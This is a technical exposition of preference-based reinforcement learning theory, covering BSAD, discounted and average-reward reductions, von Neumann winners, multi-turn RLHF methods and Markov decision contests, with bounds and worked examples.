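Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use the first rule this way to extend an episodic algorithm to discounted tasks. The algorithm, BSAD (batched sequential action dueling), learns which actions are best without estimating rewards. Its labeler compares two batches of M trajectories each and always correctly names the batch with the higher average total reward.

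Even with a perfect labeler, single comparisons can favor the route with the lower average return, and comparing batches solves this problem. In a variant of an example by Zhang and colleagues, the lift route earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0.9, while the ramp route always earns 1. The lift earns 1.81 on average but wins only one comparison in ten. A batch of M lift trajectories, with M at most 90, beats an equally large batch of ramp trajectories if it contains at least one 10. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9^M, which exceeds ½ from M = 7.

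In general, let D be the largest possible total reward and Δ the smallest gap in Q-value between a best action and any other. Zhang and colleagues prove that M = 8D²/Δ² is always enough for the better action's batch to win with probability at least 0.98. For the two routes, this formula gives 1,220 instead of 7, because it has to hold for every possible distribution of rewards. Comparing batches also removes the need for Xu and colleagues' assumption that a better policy's single trajectories win more than half the time.

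BSAD works backwards from the last step of the episode. For each step h, it proceeds as follows.

1. The robot explores during the earlier steps, heading for states that it has seldom visited at step h.
2. In the state it reaches, it takes a candidate action and then follows the rules already learned for the later steps. It does this on M visits.
3. On the next M visits, it takes a challenger instead, chosen as the action that could most plausibly beat the candidate given the answers so far.
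4. The labeler compares the two batches of partial trajectories.
5. Once every state has an action that beats all others with probability above ½, even after allowing for chance, the algorithm moves on to step h − 1.

The proof also works backward, by induction. If the later rules are optimal, a batch's average total is an unbiased estimate of Q\* for the action it tests. Comparisons of the same two actions are then independent trials with the same win probability, and if one of the actions is the best, it wins with probability above one half. The algorithm can therefore use confidence intervals to eventually identify the best action, and rely on it when moving to the previous step.

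With probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor in δ, BSAD finds the optimal policy exactly. The number of episodes is of order

H³ · S · A³ · M · log(1/δ) / (q²p²),

up to logarithms. Here q is the smallest margin above ½ by which a best action's batch wins. For each state and step, take the policy most likely to reach that state at that step; p is the smallest of these probabilities. The bound is instance-dependent because q and p describe the particular task, and no permitted error ε appears in it.

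Batch size affects the bound because larger batches increase q but take more episodes to fill. For both routes, the relevant quantity is M/q².

| M | Probability that the lift's batch wins | M/q² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.52 | 14,900 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 162 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 136 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 257 |

Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulated two-step task with D = 10. BSAD settled on the wrong policy with M = 2 or 4 but found the right one with larger batches, and the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose as M increased. It learned about as fast as Q-learning with observed rewards. BSAD took 0.17 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds for Q-learning combined with the interface of Wang and colleagues. A two-step task is weak evidence about longer ones, and the experiments did not include the discounted version.

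Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than learning from rewards, apart from factors polynomial in A and H. Their bound avoids κ, the factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns and is infinite for a perfect labeler, but this is because their labeler provides more information. Her comparisons of average totals reveal how large the rewards are, which no number of single comparisons by a perfect labeler can do. At M = 24, she has to watch 48 trajectories and average their totals without error for each answer. The bound is also large, at about 1.5 × 10¹¹ episodes even without constants, when the general formula for M is used with 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10, D = 10, Δ = 0.5, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

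Setting δ = 1/T and using the learned policy for all remaining episodes gives regret that grows only logarithmically in T if the best action is unique. If two actions are equally good, their comparison may never end. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the value of Δ so that it can stop comparing such actions.

### BSAD in a discounted task

In a discounted task that never restarts, such as controlling a robot, BSAD divides the run into frames of H steps and treats each frame as an episode that begins where the last one ended. It learns a rule for each step of a frame but keeps only the first step's rule, so the resulting policy is stationary. In an episodic task, its policy depends on the step.

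The proof couples the endless task with an H-step task that has the same transition probabilities and multiplies the reward at step h by γ^(h−1). By the episodic theorem, the first rule is optimal for the H-step task. Zhang and colleagues then bound its gap in the endless task by 2γ^H/(1−γ)², using a general inequality for errors in both directions. This is twice the bound derived above. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires frames of 1,215 steps instead of 1,146. For a tolerance of g, the number of frames is of order

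S · A³ · M · log(1/δ) · log³(1/g) / ((1−γ)³q²p²),

where p now refers to the least favourable starting state, because the algorithm cannot choose where a frame begins.

The factor M also depends on the effective horizon. The discounted total can be as high as D = 1/(1−γ), so the general formula for the batch size gives M = 8/((1−γ)²Δ²). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, that is 80,000 frames per batch.

The discounted version of the algorithm also doesn't match its proof. Its labeler adds up the rewards in a frame without discounting them, while the coupled task discounts them. In the earlier choice between a backlog of parcels (1 per step for 10 steps) and a trickle (0.2 per step forever), a frame has 73 steps when γ = 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.1. The backlog earns 10 in that frame and the trickle earns 14.6, so the labeler prefers the trickle, although the backlog has the higher discounted value.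 The proof applies only if labelers discount. With γ = 0.99, for example, a parcel delivered after 100 steps must count 37% as much as one delivered immediately.

The condition that p be positive is much stricter here than in an episodic task. For every h up to H, and from any possible start, each state must be reachable in exactly h steps under some policy. A robot in the lobby cannot be on the fifth floor two steps later, so p is 0 in an ordinary office building and the bound is infinite. The problem is worst at the first step of a frame, because the robot has had no time to travel, and BSAD keeps only the rule for that step. Letting the robot travel between frames might help, but that would be a different algorithm and would need its own proof.

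### Embedding an episode in a discounted task

A finite-horizon task can be converted exactly into a discounted one. The conversion numbers the steps of an episode from 0 to H − 1 and adds the number to the state, so that "lobby, step 3" and "lobby, step 4" are different states. It also multiplies the reward at step h by γ^(−h). After the last step, the robot enters a state where it stays forever and receives no reward.

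Discounting multiplies the reward at step h by γ^h, which cancels the factor γ^(−h), so every policy's discounted value equals its value in the original episode. Each trajectory's total also stays the same, so the comparison probabilities do too. Colaço Carr and colleagues base the conversion on occupancy measures, so it also applies to Markov decision contests, in which a preference margin replaces the reward.

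The new task has more states, however. An office task with 20 states and 50 steps becomes one with 1,001 states. A stationary policy in the new task is a step-dependent policy in the old one, so the larger state space stores the same table in a different form.

The conversion also makes the rewards larger. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, it multiplies the last reward by 175. To apply a theorem for rewards of at most 1, we have to divide all rewards and the permitted gap by 175. If the amount of data grows like one over the square of the gap, we then need about 30,000 times as much data. Choosing γ = 1 − 1/H, or 0.98 in this example, avoids this by keeping the multiplier below e, or about 2.7, for every H.

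### Embedding an episode in an average-reward task

The same embedding fails under the average criterion, because every policy that ends in a state without rewards averages 0.

If the robot instead returns to the starting distribution after each episode, a policy with episodic value V averages V/H per step. The average therefore ranks policies correctly, and a gap of g in the average corresponds to a gap of Hg in episodic value. The task is also unichain, since each episode starts from the same distribution regardless of what happened before. But the state contains the step number, so the robot can return to a state only after a multiple of H steps. The process therefore has period H, so the sum that defines relative values may not converge.

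Adding a small restart probability in every state would remove the period, but it would cut episodes short and could change which policy is best. Instead, the robot can pause at each step with probability ½ and receive no reward during the pause. Every policy's average reward becomes V/(2H), so the ranking does not change, and the robot can now return to a state after different numbers of steps. The step number within the episode still takes on the order of H² steps to become unpredictable, so a bound that depends on how fast a policy settles into its long-run frequencies will be weak for long episodes.

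### Approximating the average by a discounted value

For large γ, a policy's discounted value is close to its average multiplied by the effective horizon. To see how close, rearrange the recursion for the average so that the expected reward at step t is J + v(s_t) − v(s_(t+1)), where v is the relative value. Adding up these rewards with weights γ^t gives

V(s) = J/(1−γ) + v(s) − (weighted average of v over later states).

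The difference between v(s) and a weighted average of v cannot exceed the span, the largest difference in relative value between two states. Multiplying by 1−γ gives

|(1−γ)·V(s) − J| ≤ (1−γ)·span.

Hong and colleagues use this inequality for the best discounted value, the best average and the span of the best average policy.

A guarantee for a learned policy follows. The best discounted value is at least J\*/(1−γ) − span in every state, where J\* is the best average. Suppose the learned policy is stationary and has a discounted gap of at most g in every state. Averaging its discounted value over the states it visits in the long run gives its own average divided by 1−γ, as in Sutton and Barto's calculation. Therefore

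average gap ≤ (1−γ)·(span + g).

With a span of 20, one can get an average gap of 0.01 per step by taking, for example, γ = 0.99975 and g = 20, which gives an effective horizon of 4,000.

The gap must be at most g in every state the policy visits in the long run. A robot that very rarely strays into a dead end has only a small discounted gap at the start, but it will eventually spend almost all its time in the dead end, where it loses all the reward.

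A finite horizon can approximate the average reward too. From any state, the policy with the best average reward earns at least H·J\* − span over the next H steps, and the best H-step policy earns at least as much. If the learned rules come within g of the H-step optimum from every state, repeating them every H steps gives an average reward at most (span + g)/H below J\*. The robot does not need resets for this, but it must keep track of which of the H steps it is on.

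### Choosing the discount factor

How close γ should be to 1 depends on how long the learner will act. Let N be the number of steps. In the tabular version of their algorithm, which prepares the ground for linear tasks, Hong and colleagues choose

γ = 1 − 1/√N.

Setting γ = 1 − 1/√N for N steps gives γ = 0.999 for a million steps. The approximation then loses at most (1−γ)·span in reward per step, or span·√N in total. A γ closer to 1 would reduce this loss but increase the loss from learning. The algorithm starts with an optimistic estimate of 1/(1−γ) for every state and lowers it as data arrive. The reward lost while correcting these estimates can be on the order of S/(1−γ), or S·√N. With this choice of γ, both losses grow in proportion to √N.

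This would not be enough if the errors in the estimated transition probabilities also scaled with 1/(1−γ). The total regret could then grow like √N · √N = N, which is no guarantee at all. Hong and colleagues prevent this by clipping. Whenever the estimate for a state exceeds the lowest estimate by more than 2·span, they reduce it to that level. This never pushes an estimate below the true value, because the best discounted values of two states differ by at most 2·span. The errors then scale with the span, and the regret is of order

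span·√(S²A·N),

up to logarithms. With 20 states, 4 actions and a span of 20, this is 800,000 after a million steps, which is barely better than earning nothing. After 100 million steps it is 8 million, or 0.08 per step.

For tasks with d linear features, the main algorithm of Hong and colleagues has regret of order span·√(d³N). With d = 7, a span of 20 and N = 100 million steps, the formula gives 3.7 million. OLSVI.FH, an earlier algorithm that approximates the average by a finite horizon, has a bound of √span·(dN)^(3/4), which gives 19 million for the same values. Another earlier algorithm has the same regret as Hong and colleagues' algorithm, but its computing time grows like a power of N^d. Hong and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in N, d and the number of states and actions, so it is not suitable for very large state spaces. It also needs an upper bound on the span in advance.

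Hong and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards, so a preference-based learner would first have to estimate them. If every estimate is off by at most e, the policy that looks best can lose up to 2e per step, or 2eN over N steps. To keep this loss of order √N, e has to shrink like 1/√N, which is about 0.001 for a million steps. Measuring a single small reward difference this precisely takes about 4 million answers from a logistic labeler.

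### A discounted version of AURORAE

AURORAE, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm for learning from an expert's comparisons of actions, runs one copy of AURORA for each step of an episode, so an infinite-horizon task would need infinitely many copies. The version sketched below, which is not from their paper, uses only one.

In each of T runs, the robot begins in a starting state and uses AURORA's current rule for drawing actions. Before each action, the robot stops with probability 1−γ, so with γ = 0.99 it takes 99 actions on average. In the state where it stops, AURORA draws two actions and decides whether to ask the expert which is better. AURORA then updates its rule before the next run.

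The probability of stopping after t actions is (1−γ)γ^t, which is 1−γ times the weight of step t in the performance difference lemma. Writing s for the stopping state and a for an action that the rule draws there,

value gap = (1/(1−γ)) · E[V^E(s) − Q^E(s, a)].

As in AURORAE, the gap comes from AURORA's regret in a single decision, minus the learner's possible lead over the expert (Adv). AURORA's bound also covers stopping states that depend on what it has learned so far. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, then, up to logarithms and with high probability,

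regret ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · min{√(ATβ), A²β²·dim/Δ} − Adv

queries ≤ min{T, A³β³·dim²/Δ²}.

The factor H in AURORAE's regret becomes 1/(1−γ), and the factor H in the number of queries disappears because the robot asks at most one question per run. The caretaker no longer has to teach the same choice separately for each step, and the learned policy is stationary.

The construction has several requirements:

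- **Resets.** Somebody has to return the robot to a starting state after each run. Without this, each run would begin where the last one stopped. The bound would still hold, because Sekhari and colleagues allow arbitrary starting states, but it would compare the learner with the expert from wherever the robot happens to be.
- **Discounted answers.** The expert has to compare futures by their discounted reward, with the same γ that defines the value. His policy has to be stationary too, since otherwise Q^E would depend on the time.
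- **Rescaled scores.** A difference in Q^E can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so we generally have to multiply all scores by 1−γ.

Rescaling changes the worst-case regret to √(ATβ)/(1−γ)². As in AURORAE, rescaling is unnecessary if a single action never changes the expert's expected total by more than 1. In that case, with γ = 0.99, A = 4 and β = 4,000, reaching an average gap of 1 out of 100 takes about 1.6 × 10⁸ runs, ignoring constants. If the expert answers according to rescaled scores, it takes about 1.6 × 10¹² runs, even if β stays the same.

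### Regret in a single endless run

Without resets, we also need a new definition of regret. We can't just compare the discounted reward of the whole run with the best possible value, because with γ = 0.99, a reward after 10,000 steps has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even if the robot has learned to act well by then, the total barely changes.

One alternative is to measure the gap afresh at every step, as the difference between the best discounted value from the current state and that of the current policy. If at most N(ε) steps have a gap above ε, the gaps over the first m steps add up to at most

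∫ min{m, N(ε)} dε,

where ε runs from 0 to 1/(1−γ). This is the conversion from uniform-PAC guarantees to regret that Steier describes for episodes, with steps in their place. If N(ε) = C/ε², the sum is at most 2√(Cm). It is not the amount of reward lost, however, because gaps at neighbouring steps count much of the same future more than once. For lost reward, the average criterion is the natural choice.

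The table collects the conversions for both criteria.

| | Carries over directly | Carries over at a cost | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Episodic guarantees, if each run can begin again from the starting distribution | BSAD with frames, if every state is reachable from every other within any number of steps up to H | Guarantees from a fixed start, if the robot never returns there |
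| Stationarity | Finite to discounted, with the step number in the state | Discounted to finite, using the first rule forever: gap of up to γ^H/(1−γ)² | Separate rules for H steps, which leave later steps undefined |
| Policy-class size | Cloning bounds with one rule for all steps | Cloning bounds with a separate rule for each of H steps: H times as many demonstrations | Cloning bounds with a separate rule for every step of an endless run |
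| Range of returns | Bounds for totals of at most 1 | AURORAE with rescaled scores: worst-case regret larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ) | Useful bounds containing κ, if returns range up to 1/(1−γ) and the link is logistic |
| Regret without episodes | Uniform-PAC bounds, as a sum of gaps from the current states | Average-reward regret through discounting: an extra (1−γ)·span per step | Discounted regret measured once, from the start of the run |

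## Preferences that no reward can represent, in finite episodes

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that every trajectory has a hidden score and that the labeler tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher score. But some reasonable preferences do not fit any score. Suppose the robot can reach the loading bay by the lift, the ramp or the yard, and a labeler ranks the three routes on three features.

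| Route | Speed | Safety | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ramp | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Yard | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If she prefers whichever route is better on two of the three features, the lift beats the ramp, the ramp beats the yard, and the yard beats the lift. Colaço Carr and colleagues trace this kind of example to a 1954 article by Kenneth May. The same table describes Condorcet's paradox if the columns stand for three people instead of three features. Each person then has a consistent ranking, but the majority votes form a cycle. A company that pools the answers of many labelers can therefore get cyclic data even if every labeler is consistent.

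A reward for these routes would have to satisfy r(lift) > r(ramp) > r(yard) > r(lift), which is impossible. Here the preferences between outcomes form a cycle, whereas in the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, every outcome had a score and only the policies' win rates formed a cycle. No total reward fits these preferences, so a policy's expected total reward, and therefore its value, is undefined.

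The preference margin M(x, y) is the probability that the labeler prefers x to y, minus ½. It is ½ for a sure win, 0 for a tie and −½ for a sure loss. If margins were differences in reward, M(lift, yard) would equal M(lift, ramp) + M(ramp, yard) = ½ + ½ = 1, but it is actually −½.

A program that fits Bradley-Terry rewards to such data will still assign each route a reward. If the data are perfectly balanced, the three rewards are equal, but a few stray answers are enough to put one route ahead. The robot then always takes that route and loses every comparison with one of the other two. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this in a simulation with three groups of raters and three options, where the policy trained on a fitted reward typically settled on one option.

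### A policy that no rival beats

Tsuchiya and colleagues handled such preferences by giving each action a Borda score, but the action with the highest score can lose a direct comparison with another action. The von Neumann winner is a policy whose expected margin against every other policy is at least 0 when the two policies independently produce one trajectory each and the labeler compares the trajectories.

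In the example, the winner takes each route with probability 1/3. Against a rival that always takes the lift, it wins when it takes the yard, loses when it takes the ramp and ties when it takes the lift, so its expected margin is 0. When the margins are unequal, the probabilities are too. For example, if the lift beats the ramp by 0.1, the ramp beats the yard by 0.2 and the yard beats the lift by 0.3, each route's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The winner then takes the lift with probability 1/3, the ramp with probability 1/2 and the yard with probability 1/6.

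Such a policy always exists in a finite task. Let v be the largest expected margin that a policy can guarantee against every rival. A rival can use the same policy and guarantee v for itself, so v cannot be positive. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, some rival policy can hold every opponent to a margin of at most v. Anyone who adopts that policy guarantees at least −v, so v cannot be negative either. So v = 0, and a policy that guarantees 0 is a von Neumann winner. When two players both use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires random choices, and a robot that must commit to one route can guarantee only −½.

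Wang and colleagues add an argument from voting theory. The von Neumann winner is the only solution that satisfies two consistency conditions. One of these conditions is that merging two groups of voters with the same winner does not change the winner.

### When the winner needs memory

Suppose the robot paints a door in two steps, one half at a time, using colour a, b or c for each half. Its state does not record the first colour. Labelers always prefer a door in one colour to a door in two. Among single-coloured doors, they prefer aa to bb, bb to cc and cc to aa. Two-coloured doors tie with each other.

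The winning policy paints aa, bb and cc equally often, so it needs memory of the first colour to choose the second. A memoryless policy that chooses uniformly at each step produces each of the nine possible doors with probability 1/9. Against a policy that always paints aa, its aa door ties, the results of bb and cc cancel, and the six two-coloured doors all lose, so it loses by 6/9 × ½ = 1/3.

Other memoryless policies hardly improve on this, even if they use a different rule at each step. The best of them chooses a with probability 0.59 and b with probability 0.41 at both steps, and it still loses by 0.328 to aa and to cc. Since aa and cc are also memoryless, every memoryless policy loses to some other memoryless policy. The minimax theorem does not apply to this class because a mixture of memoryless policies, such as choosing aa half the time and bb half the time, may require memory. This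 could not happen if a reward represented the preferences, because some memoryless policy would then do as well as the best history-dependent one.

Memory matters here because labelers judge the whole history. If they compared only final states, a step-dependent policy would be enough, because every history-dependent policy has a step-dependent counterpart that reaches each state at each step with the same probability. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that the earlier papers on such preferences do not compare memoryless with history-dependent policies.

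### Two players, then one

Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a two-player game. Each player acts in their own copy of the task and sees only that copy. The payoff is the labeler's preference between the two trajectories, and it is the only link between the copies. In any equilibrium, both players' policies are von Neumann winners of the original task.

If the labeler compares only final states, each player can treat its opponent as a source of changing rewards. After every round, the player with the preferred final state receives 1 and the other receives 0. Both run an existing algorithm for tasks whose rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. If neither has regret above R against the best fixed policy in hindsight, their average policies over T rounds are within 2R/T of an equilibrium. Let ε be the permitted optimality gap, the largest expected margin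 by which any rival beats the learned policy. With a table of S states and A actions, the method needs on the order of

S²AH³/ε²

comparisons. For tasks with d linear features, the corresponding number is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which for H = 10 contains a factor of 10¹⁴. When labelers compare whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/ε² times terms for the complexity of the possible transitions and preferences, but they claim efficient computation only for final states.

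Swamy and colleagues showed that one player is enough. Their learner plays against its own current policy, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let π_1, …, π_K be its policies over K iterations, and let R bound its regret. For every rival π,

Σ M(π, π_k) − Σ M(π_k, π_k) ≤ R.

The second sum is 0 because no policy beats itself. Dividing by K shows that π beats the average of the learner's policies by at most R/K. The robot plays this average by picking one of the K policies at random before each episode and following it to the end.

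In the version for episodes, the learner keeps a separate rule for every history and compares whole trajectories. It updates its action probabilities like the actor in SPOIL, but in place of a Q-value it uses the expected margin against its current policy after taking the action. The optimality gap is then at most

4H·√(log A/K).

(Swamy and colleagues count a sure win as 1, so their constant is 8.) If one policy clearly beats all others, the guaranteed gap shrinks faster, like 1/K, but it is also proportional to the number of candidate policies. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are about 10¹² deterministic stationary policies, so the faster rate would give a better guarantee only after an enormous number of iterations.

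A separate rule for every history is equally impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Swamy and colleagues used memoryless neural networks in their experiments and rewarded each trajectory by its win rate against 10 to 100 recent ones. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that replacing history-dependent policies with memoryless ones is unjustified here, and the painted door example shows that it can fail.

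### Conversations with several turns

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to dialogue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. An action is a complete reply, and the state contains the conversation so far, so comparing two final states means comparing two whole conversations. They argue against asking labelers about single turns, because a chatbot that asks for more details may look worse than one that answers at once until the labeler sees what the user's reply makes possible.

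Their algorithm, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), also plays against itself, but with a penalty of α times the policy's distance from a fixed reference policy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions over conversations. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and the last policy converges to it, so no averaging is necessary. For small α, the distance from the equilibrium to the policy after K updates is at most

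32H/(α²(K+1)).

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a proof of the same 1/K rate for single replies.

The rate is worse for the original game, because the algorithm converges to the winner of the penalised game. In the original game, a rival can beat that policy by up to α times the rival's distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy chooses uniformly, this distance can be as large as H·log A. Keeping this margin small therefore requires a small α, which makes the bound above much larger. Combining the two errors in the simplest way gives 256·H³·(log A)²/ε⁴ updates.

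Lang and colleagues tested the method on small language models, with a teacher program that had to explain a topic to a student program. A larger model judged the conversations and in 86% of cases preferred those of an MTPO variant to those of a method with a fitted reward. In a second task, selling a car, the true reward was the price. MTPO learned only from comparisons but reached an average reward of 57.1, against 58.4 for a program trained on the price itself.

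Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, take the opposite view of single turns. At each of the H steps, their labeler compares two history-action pairs, which are the conversations up to and including the latest reply. The score is the sum of the H win probabilities. They argue that this reveals which steps were right or wrong, but it also changes the goal. If a chatbot that asks for details loses the first of two comparisons and wins the second, it only ties on the sum, although everyone prefers its finished conversation.

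Wu and colleagues' first algorithm, MPO, resembles that of Swamy and colleagues. When preferences form a cycle, such a learner tends to respond too late. While it mostly paints aa, it shifts towards cc, and by then bb would be the right response. Their second algorithm, OMPO, is optimistic in the sense that it predicts the next margins as twice the latest ones minus the previous ones. This reduces the number of updates from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. For the summed score, Wu and colleagues state that OMPO needs order H/ε updates, but their formula also contains the logarithm of one over the smallest probability of any history under the reference policy. That logarithm is at least H·log A, so the number of updates grows quadratically in H.

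In ten random grid tasks, OMPO came very close to the winner after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000. With a language model, the two were almost equal. On a ten-point scale for conversations, MPO raised the score from 6.22 to 6.73 and OMPO raised it to 6.78, while the best method that judged complete conversations reached 6.58. Lang and colleagues found instead that training on complete conversations beat training on single turns. The tasks and judges were different, so these results do not show which kind of comparison is better.

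The table applies the bounds to a task with 20 states, 4 actions and H = 10. The target is ε = 0.05 per comparison, so that no rival wins more than 55% of the time. The reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random.

| Method | Compared | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Final states | 640 million comparisons, without constants |
| Swamy and colleagues | Whole trajectories | 890,000 updates |
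| Lang and colleagues, without the penalty in the goal | Final states | 79 billion updates |
| Wu and colleagues, MPO | History-action pairs | 890,000 updates |
| Wu and colleagues, OMPO | History-action pairs | at least 3,900 updates |

Updates and comparisons are very different units. The theorems behind the last four rows assume that the learner knows its exact expected margins at every update, and estimating them takes many comparisons per update.

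### What this guarantees about an expert

The guarantee for a von Neumann winner covers every rival policy, including the expert's. If the optimality gap is 0.05, labelers prefer a rival's trajectory to the learner's at most 55% of the time. The learner needs no demonstrations to get this guarantee.

When a reward does exist, one can ask what this implies for value. Suppose the start is fixed, the transitions are deterministic, and two total rewards differ by at most D. A rival can then follow the best trajectory every time. For the logistic link φ, the margin of a difference d between 0 and D is at least d/D times φ(D) − ½, so

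value gap ≤ ε·D/(φ(D) − ½).

For D = 10 and ε = 0.05, the value gap is at most 1. The bound also holds for a perfect labeler, with φ(D) = 1.

With random transitions, no such conversion is possible in general, because a margin measures how often a policy wins, not by how much. In the example used for BSAD, the lift earned 1.81 on average and the ramp only 1, but the lift lost nine comparisons out of ten. For a perfect labeler, always taking the ramp is therefore the von Neumann winner, with an optimality gap of 0. If the lift's occasional reward of 10 were 1,000, an expert who takes the lift would earn about 101 on average, but the labeler's answers would not change. Swamy and colleagues state that the winner is the best policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Wang and colleagues add the condition that transitions are deterministic, and this example shows why some such condition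 is necessary. A linear link is an exception, because the expected margin is then half the difference in value, which limits the value gap to 2ε.

When preferences are cyclic, there is no value gap to bound, and a guarantee against the expert alone is weaker than it would be with a reward. With a reward, a learner whose value is within ε of the expert's is also at most ε below every policy that the expert matches or outperforms. With cyclic preferences, the learner's margin against the expert does not bound its margin against the policies that the expert beats. For example, a robot that always takes the yard beats an expert who always takes the lift, and that expert beats anyone who takes the ramp, but the robot loses to the ramp every time.

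## Preferences that no reward can represent, in tasks without end

Labelers cannot compare whole trajectories of a robot that never stops working, but they can compare single moments, such as one robot driving up the ramp and another waiting for the lift. Colaço Carr and colleagues use these comparisons to define the Markov decision contest. Like a Markov decision process, a contest has states, actions and transition probabilities, but a preference margin M replaces the reward. For any two state-action pairs, M((s, a), (s′, a′)) measures how strongly the labelers prefer the first to the second. Swapping the two pairs must change the sign of M. The margin can be a win probability minus ½, as in the previous section, or it can use another scale.

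### The average margin

Let x and x′ be the long-run occupancy measures of two policies π and π′, which give the share of steps spent at each state-action pair. The average margin of π over π′ is

M̄(π, π′) = Σ x(s, a) · x′(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)).

This is the expected margin if we stop both robots at independent random moments and compare what they are doing. A policy is optimal if its average margin over every rival is at least 0. A policy's optimality gap is the largest average margin by which any rival beats it.

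Suppose the robot delivers parcels to the loading bay forever. At the depot it chooses a route, and the round trip takes one step by the lift, two by the ramp and three through the yard. On every step, the lift beats the ramp, the ramp beats the yard and the yard beats the lift, each with a margin of ½. If the robot picks the three routes equally often, it spends 1/6 of its time on the lift route, 1/3 on the ramp and 1/2 in the yard. A rival that always takes the ramp wins when the robot is in the yard and loses when the robot is on the lift route, so the rival leads by ½ × 1/2 − ½ × 1/6 = 1/6. No rival does better, so the robot's optimality gap is 1/6.

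The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each route. Because the trips differ in length, it chooses the lift with probability 6/11, the ramp with 3/11 and the yard with 2/11.

### Average reward as a special case

Every average-reward task is also a contest, with M((s, a), (s′, a′)) = r(s, a) − r(s′, a′). The entries of each occupancy measure add up to 1, so the double sum becomes

M̄(π, π′) = J(π) − J(π′),

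where J is the average reward per step. The optimality gap is therefore the best average reward minus the policy's own. If it is at most ε, the policy's average reward is at most ε below that of any expert, even an expert with memory.

This guarantee also holds when transitions are random. The von Neumann winner in the previous section had no such guarantee because its margins measured only how often one outcome beats another, while the margin here includes the size of the difference in reward. If the margins are instead win probabilities minus ½ and form a cycle, a gap of 0.05 means only that a labeler who compares random moments from the two runs prefers the expert's at most 55% of the time.

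### Bradley-Terry probabilities as margins

If a hidden reward explains the labelers' answers, the margin has to be the difference in reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues warn that using the Bradley-Terry probability computed from that difference as the margin changes the optimal policy.

For example, policy A receives a reward of 10 on a tenth of its steps and 0 on the rest, while policy B receives 0.5 on every step. A's average reward is 1, twice B's. A logistic labeler comparing single steps almost certainly prefers A's step in a tenth of comparisons and prefers it with probability 0.38 in the rest, so she prefers A's step with probability 0.44 overall. B therefore beats A when the margin is φ(r − r′) − ½.

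To fix this, the learner puts the margin M inside the link function φ. It assumes that labelers prefer the first pair with probability φ(M) and estimates M from their answers. With the logistic link, M is the logarithm of the odds, and with unlimited data the estimate equals r − r′. Large margins are still hard to estimate, because the labeler almost never makes a mistake.

When preferences are cyclic, no hidden reward determines the right scale for measuring them. Suppose labelers prefer the lift to the ramp in 60% of cases, the ramp to the yard in 70%, and the yard to the lift in 99%. The optimal policy spends 62% of its time on the ramp if the margins are win probabilities minus ½, and 79% if they are log odds. The designer has to decide how much more a nearly unanimous preference should count than a slight one.

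### Why a stationary policy is enough

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) showed that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the goal. Colaço Carr and colleagues later proved that every finite unichain contest has a stationary policy that is optimal, even against rivals with memory.

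The average margin depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure. In a unichain task, stationary policies can produce every occupancy measure, so memory gives neither the robot nor its rivals any new options. The set of these measures is convex, and the average margin is linear in both the robot's measure and the rival's, so the minimax theorem applies directly to stationary policies. As in the previous section, the best margin a policy can guarantee is 0.

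The policy follows from its occupancy measure:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ in state s. In the delivery example, the robot chooses the lift on 1/3 of all steps. It chooses the ramp on 1/6 and the yard on 1/9, because the remaining steps of those trips take place away from the depot. Dividing each number by their sum, 11/18, gives the probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

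The optimal policy may have to choose at random, unlike in an average-reward task. Each of the three deterministic policies in the example has an optimality gap of ½.

The painted door example in the previous section required a policy with memory because labelers judged two steps together. A contest compares single steps, so it can represent this example only if the state records the first colour. More generally, the state must include everything about the past that affects the labelers' preferences. If they judge the whole run, that record keeps growing, and the contest no longer has finitely many states.

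The criterion therefore cannot represent some preferences. One robot might choose a route at random once and keep to it forever, while another varies its route from trip to trip. If both have the same expected share of time on each route, they have the same average margin over every rival. A labeler who dislikes monotony cannot express this by comparing single moments, unless the state includes the robot's recent routes.

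### Tasks that are not unichain

Without the unichain condition, stationary policies can be worse than non-stationary ones. Suppose the robot starts in a lobby, where it can wait or go through a one-way door to either the ramp or the yard. Once it enters either one, it can never leave. Labelers prefer the lobby to the ramp, the ramp to the yard, and the yard to the lobby, each with a margin of ½.

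An optimal policy picks one of the three places with equal probability at the first step and stays there. No stationary policy can do this. If a stationary policy has any chance of leaving the lobby at each step, the robot eventually leaves for certain, so its long-run share of time there is 0, while a policy that never leaves gives a share of 1. The best stationary policy goes to the ramp with probability 2/3 and to the yard with probability 1/3, and it still loses to some other policy by 1/6. If the preferences came from a reward instead of forming a cycle, some stationary policy would be optimal even in this task.

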